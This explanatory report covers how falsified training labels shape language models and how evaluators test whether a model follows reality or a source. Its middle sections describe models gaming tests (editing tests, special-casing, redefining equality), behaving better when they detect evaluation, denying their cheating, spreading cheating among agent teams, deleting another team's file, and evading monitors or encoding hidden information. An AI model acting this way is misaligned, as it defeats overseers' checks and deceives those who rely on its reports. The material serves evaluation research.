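Some evidence suggests that models can learn to treat sources differently. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models on reliable statements marked with one tag and unreliable statements marked with another. The models later learned more from new statements with the reliable tag. This suggests that a source label works best when the training data also shows how often that source is right.

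A warning alone is much less effective. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that each began with a notice that the content was false. The models could recognise the warning when asked whether to trust the documents, but the training still shifted their beliefs. The notices had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims and reduced belief only in outrageous ones. A report of 5.1% growth instead of 4.8% is plausible, so a general warning about the office's figures would probably have little effect.

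Those documents still presented the false claims as fact after the warning. Writing "the office reported 5.1%" every time might work better, because the model would never see "growth was 5.1%" on its own. None of these experiments tested that wording on official statistics. Before relying on it, a developer could train one model with the attribution and one without, then compare their answers to audited questions about actual growth.

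Web text is also difficult to attribute, because copies often don't identify their source. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state material came from a known government or news site. A developer who labelled documents by web address alone could miss most of the rest, and would also need to search for copied passages to find them.

The alternative is to remove the material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. The paper cites investigations of the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models more than human readers. Filtering reduces the risk that a model will absorb such claims, but it may also make the model worse at recognising them or predicting what the source will say next.

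## Testing whether a model follows reality or the source

An evaluator can't use ordinary accuracy to tell whether a model follows reality or the source, because the two kinds of model differ systematically only where the source is wrong. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs questions whose labels are false.

### Counting answers to questions with false labels

The simplest test reuses an audit sample. The evaluator takes the audited questions whose labels turned out to be false, puts them to the model, and counts how often it gives the true answer instead of the label. In the growth-target example, the reality-matching model gives the true answer to 90% of these questions and the label-matching model to 10%. With 50 questions, the standard error of each figure is

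√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.04

The gap is so large that even ten questions would usually be enough to tell these two models apart. The larger sample is for models that fall somewhere in between. If a model follows the office on a share *s* of questions and reality on the rest, and is 90% accurate at both, it will match the truth on

0.9 − 0.8 × s

of the questions with false labels. A score of 50% would mean that it follows the office half the time. A model that guesses at random also scores 50%, but it does no better on true labels, where the mixed model still scores 90%.

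All the false labels in this example are yeses, so a model that always answered no would get a perfect score. The evaluator should therefore also ask about regions that really did beat their targets.

| Model | Answers yes when growth beat the target | Answers yes when the office hid a miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-matching | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Label-matching | 90% | 90% | 0 |
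| Always answers no | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Both groups of regions have the label "yes", so a model can separate them only by using other information. If the office falsifies narrow misses, the hits in the comparison should be narrow too. Otherwise a model could do well by answering "no" whenever growth was close to the target, without using any other information about the region.

The test is particularly useful for comparing a model before and after training on the office's labels, since the questions are equally difficult both times. A fall from 90% to 60% would suggest that the trained model follows the office on more than a third of questions.

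To find 50 false labels, an evaluator would need to audit about 167 randomly chosen growth questions, or about 117 if they audit only those labelled yes. If 2% of labels were false, they would need to audit about 2,500 randomly chosen questions.

### Where to find false labels

Checking a model's answers against later revisions is a cheap alternative to a large audit. For example, asking a model about US job growth in May 2025 shows whether it follows the first estimate or the much lower revised one. But nobody is known to have gained from the first figure, so the question tests how a model handles honest error. A model that gives the revised figure may also have learned only that later numbers are better, in which case it would repeat a falsified revision. Revisions are a better test of falsification when they come from someone who had no stake in the original figure, such as an outside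 auditor.

Exposed frauds don't have this weakness, because somebody clearly gained. But a model may know the truth about a famous fraud such as Enron only from reading about it. If 30 of the 50 test questions concerned well-known scandals, a label-matching model that remembered all of those and got 10% of the other 20 right would score 64%, and would seem to mostly follow reality.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting results for famous and obscure cases separately, or by using frauds exposed after the model's training cutoff. They can also ask the model whether it recognises the company and drop the cases where it says yes, although a model may not report everything it learned in training. Even then, the sample leaves out frauds that nobody has exposed.

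Planted errors avoid the selection problem because the evaluator knows the truth from the start. One way to plant them is to write fictional cases. The model receives electricity use, freight traffic and tax receipts for an invented region, along with the office's announcement, which agrees with the other evidence in only some cases. Since the region doesn't exist, the model can't have memorised the answer.

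A developer who wants to know whether training on falsified labels will teach a model to reproduce them can plant errors in the training data instead. They take reliable figures from elsewhere, relabel the narrow misses as hits, train a model on the result, and test it on narrow misses it hasn't seen. But the developer has to guess the falsifier's rule, and a model that doesn't learn a crude planted error may still learn a subtle real one.

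### Asking what the source will report and what is true

For each region, the evaluator can ask two questions in separate conversations: "Did the office report that growth beat its target?" and "Did growth actually beat its target?" When the office has hidden a miss, the correct answers are yes to the first and no to the second. The evaluator needs both answers because a model can answer the second question correctly without knowing what the office reported.

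| Office reported a hit? | Growth beat the target? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model knows the report and doesn't rely on it |
| Yes | Yes | It believes the report, or repeats it even when asked about reality |
| No | No | It has a good estimate of growth and assumes the office was honest |
| No | Yes | It is guessing or confused |

A model that can answer both questions would suit both the bond trader and the lender. If it were 90% accurate on each question and its mistakes on one were unrelated to its mistakes on the other, it would get both right 81% of the time.

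The test also needs pairs in which the office told the truth, so that both answers are the same. Otherwise a model could do well by learning that paired questions always have different answers. Some questions should also leave out the word "actually", because it hints that something is wrong with the official figure and most users won't provide that hint.

When a model answers yes to both questions, the evaluator still has to determine whether it treats the official claim as true or only repeats it. It can help to ask about a consequence of growth without mentioning the target, such as whether tax revenue rose as much as the region had budgeted. A model that only repeats the claim may answer this correctly, while one that treats the claim as true should predict higher revenue. Some models would give the official answer to all of these questions and still contain the correct information, as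 the censored Chinese models did until researchers found ways to elicit it.

### Tests that contradict the task

Planted errors are easiest to use in programming, where a task usually has written instructions and automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of two existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. A model that passes must have followed the tests instead of the instructions.

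The researchers used a language model to change the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result, for example 3 where the instructions imply 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so no legitimate program can pass both. For the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in large programs, the researchers removed any changed task that the original correct solution or an empty one could still pass. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because it has no standard solutions.

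Models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed to stop and explain if a test was wrong, but GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test, gave a different answer each time they ran, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

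Small changes in the set-up made a large difference. The table shows results on the conflicting versions.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
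| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them without that drop in performance, but it didn't stop the other ways of cheating.

Passing a one-off task, where a test contradicts the instructions, is weaker evidence of cheating than passing a conflicting task, where two tests contradict each other. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many tests with requirements missing from the instructions, so a programmer who noticed a mismatch might reasonably trust the test. Trusting the tests doesn't justify a pass on a conflicting task, because the two tests can't both be right.

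A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. More capable models generally cheated more, which suggests that some weaker models scored low because they couldn't find a way to cheat. The score also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and there can be many of them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests AI models, first inspected unusually high scores by OpenAI's o3. It then examined every run on the task families where it had found cheating, and found far more cheating because many attempts hadn't raised the run's score.

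Evaluators also cannot rely on another model to detect cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave AI monitors records of successful cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting loopholes that leave a detectable trace when a model uses them. This works on tasks that a model can also complete honestly, though it reliably detects only the use of planted loopholes.

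### How often current models cheat

Journalists reported in early December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat, based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the detailed figures for the 20 models tested.

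| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to some of the AI developers it ranks.

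The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is evidence of progress within one model family. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tasks isn't comparable to GPT-5's 54% on ImpossibleBench, because an agent can complete Gray Swan's tasks honestly but can pass ImpossibleBench's only by cheating.

Cheating rates vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* recorded rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 earlier models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure lowered the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but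 four models cheated more under the stricter instructions.

A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single task. The line may also have reminded the models to behave. Still, a 27-point drop from one added line is a good reason to test models on tasks that look like normal work.

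Asking models whether they cheated isn't a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it.

Tests of single agents can also miss how agents behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that plans to use agents in teams should therefore test them that way.

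All these tests measure whether a model will exploit a faulty check, not whether it accepts a false statistic. A label-matching model that accepts and repeats the office's growth figures isn't exploiting a faulty check, so it could get a perfect score on every test.

### When nobody can tell which labels are false

Sometimes the evaluator has no labels known to be false, because the deception would fool any human who checked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone tampers with a camera, the predicted picture may look fine even though the model has information that something is wrong. Training a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge.

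In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The developer adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the prediction model's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for scenes they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly:

- a *direct translator*, which reports what the prediction model has worked out about the diamond
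- a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training because the people who labelled those scenes were right about them. They differ only when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. More training data of the same kind can't separate them, just as more growth questions with true labels can't separate the reality-matching and label-matching models.

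Adding scenes with detected tampering to the training data helps only up to a point, because a reporter could learn to simulate a better-informed human, who would still be fooled by cleverer tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer training sets and argue that none solves the problem.

In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but found a possible counterexample to each main family of ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the world changes, even if the video stays the same. A human simulator could get round this by picking at random among the events that would fit the video. Another was to reward answers that help a second AI model with some task. The reporter could encode useful information in its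 choice of words while still giving the human's answer.

These counterexamples are thought experiments, and some depend on assumptions that the organisation calls pessimistic. They show that the proposals could fail, but not how often ordinary training produces a human simulator. In many cases, reporting the truth may be simpler than simulating a person who has been fooled.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

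Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made the problem testable with four datasets, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has a true outcome and several measurements of it. The measurements are always right in the *trusted* part of each dataset, but in the *untrusted* part they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure. The developer can see every measurement but doesn't know the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

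| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Trusted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after some code has run? | Checks of shine, hardness and printed description | Only simple actions that can't fool the checks |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | Simple stories |
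| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of an edited version of the text | A separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Is a program right? | Its tests | Programs of up to four lines |

The task is to separate real successes from fake ones using a model that has learned to predict the measurements. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

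The simplest approach is to train a model on the trusted part alone and hope that it learns to predict the outcome instead of the measurements. Roger and colleagues compared this with several methods that use *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe is trained to recognise untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, a sign of possible tampering, and is then applied to examples in which all the measurements are positive to find similar internal activity. A second probe is trained to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes will look the most unusual. A third method removes the internal information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted part using what is left.

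Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, leaving out the untrusted examples with negative measurements. This is meant to stop the prediction from relying on signs of tampering.

On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple ones. In the paper's text, they fall well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in its summary table they come close to it. The probe for disagreement did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat the simple methods on text properties. Some simpler methods scored below 0.5 on the stories, which means they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. No method helped much with the programs, where the model predicted even the measurements poorly.

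The probe for disagreement would suit the growth-target example if electricity use, freight traffic and the official figure were all available. An evaluator could train it to recognize interference using regions where the three conflict. But evaluators often have only one measurement, such as a company's accounts. If the source controls all the measurements, they may never disagree, which would leave no examples for training the probe.

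Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets are artificial. In two of them, failed tampering never leaves strong evidence behind, though in practice it often would. The models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. A developer would need to repeat the tests on a current model before trusting a probe to find false labels.

Researchers have since tried a related test on models trained to answer truthfully when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. Probes trained only on Alice questions recovered most of the lost accuracy on Bob questions, so the models still contained much of the information needed for a true answer.

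That result is encouraging, but those models had a clear signal for when to answer falsely and had also learned the true answers. Falsified growth figures come with no such signal, and a model trained only on official announcements may not contain a true answer for a probe to find.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What it needs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known-false labels | An audit, or later evidence that the source doesn't control | Why the model gave the answer, or how it handles frauds nobody has found |
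| Paired questions | The true answer and the published one | What a model knows if it gives the official answer to both |
| Planted errors | Reliable data to alter, or invented cases | How the model responds to falsification of a different kind |
| Impossible coding tasks | Clear instructions and tests that contradict them | Whether a model that fails was honest or just unable to cheat |
| Cheating rates on ordinary tasks | A dependable way to recognise cheating | Whether the model believes false information, or behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
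| Probes | Access to the model's internal activity and some trusted examples | Anything the model never learned |

A developer with an audit sample should start with the known-false labels and add the paired question, which takes almost no extra work once the true answers are available. Probes are better used to choose further cases for people to investigate. The developer can then add each case whose label turns out to be false to the basic test, provided it is kept out of the training data.
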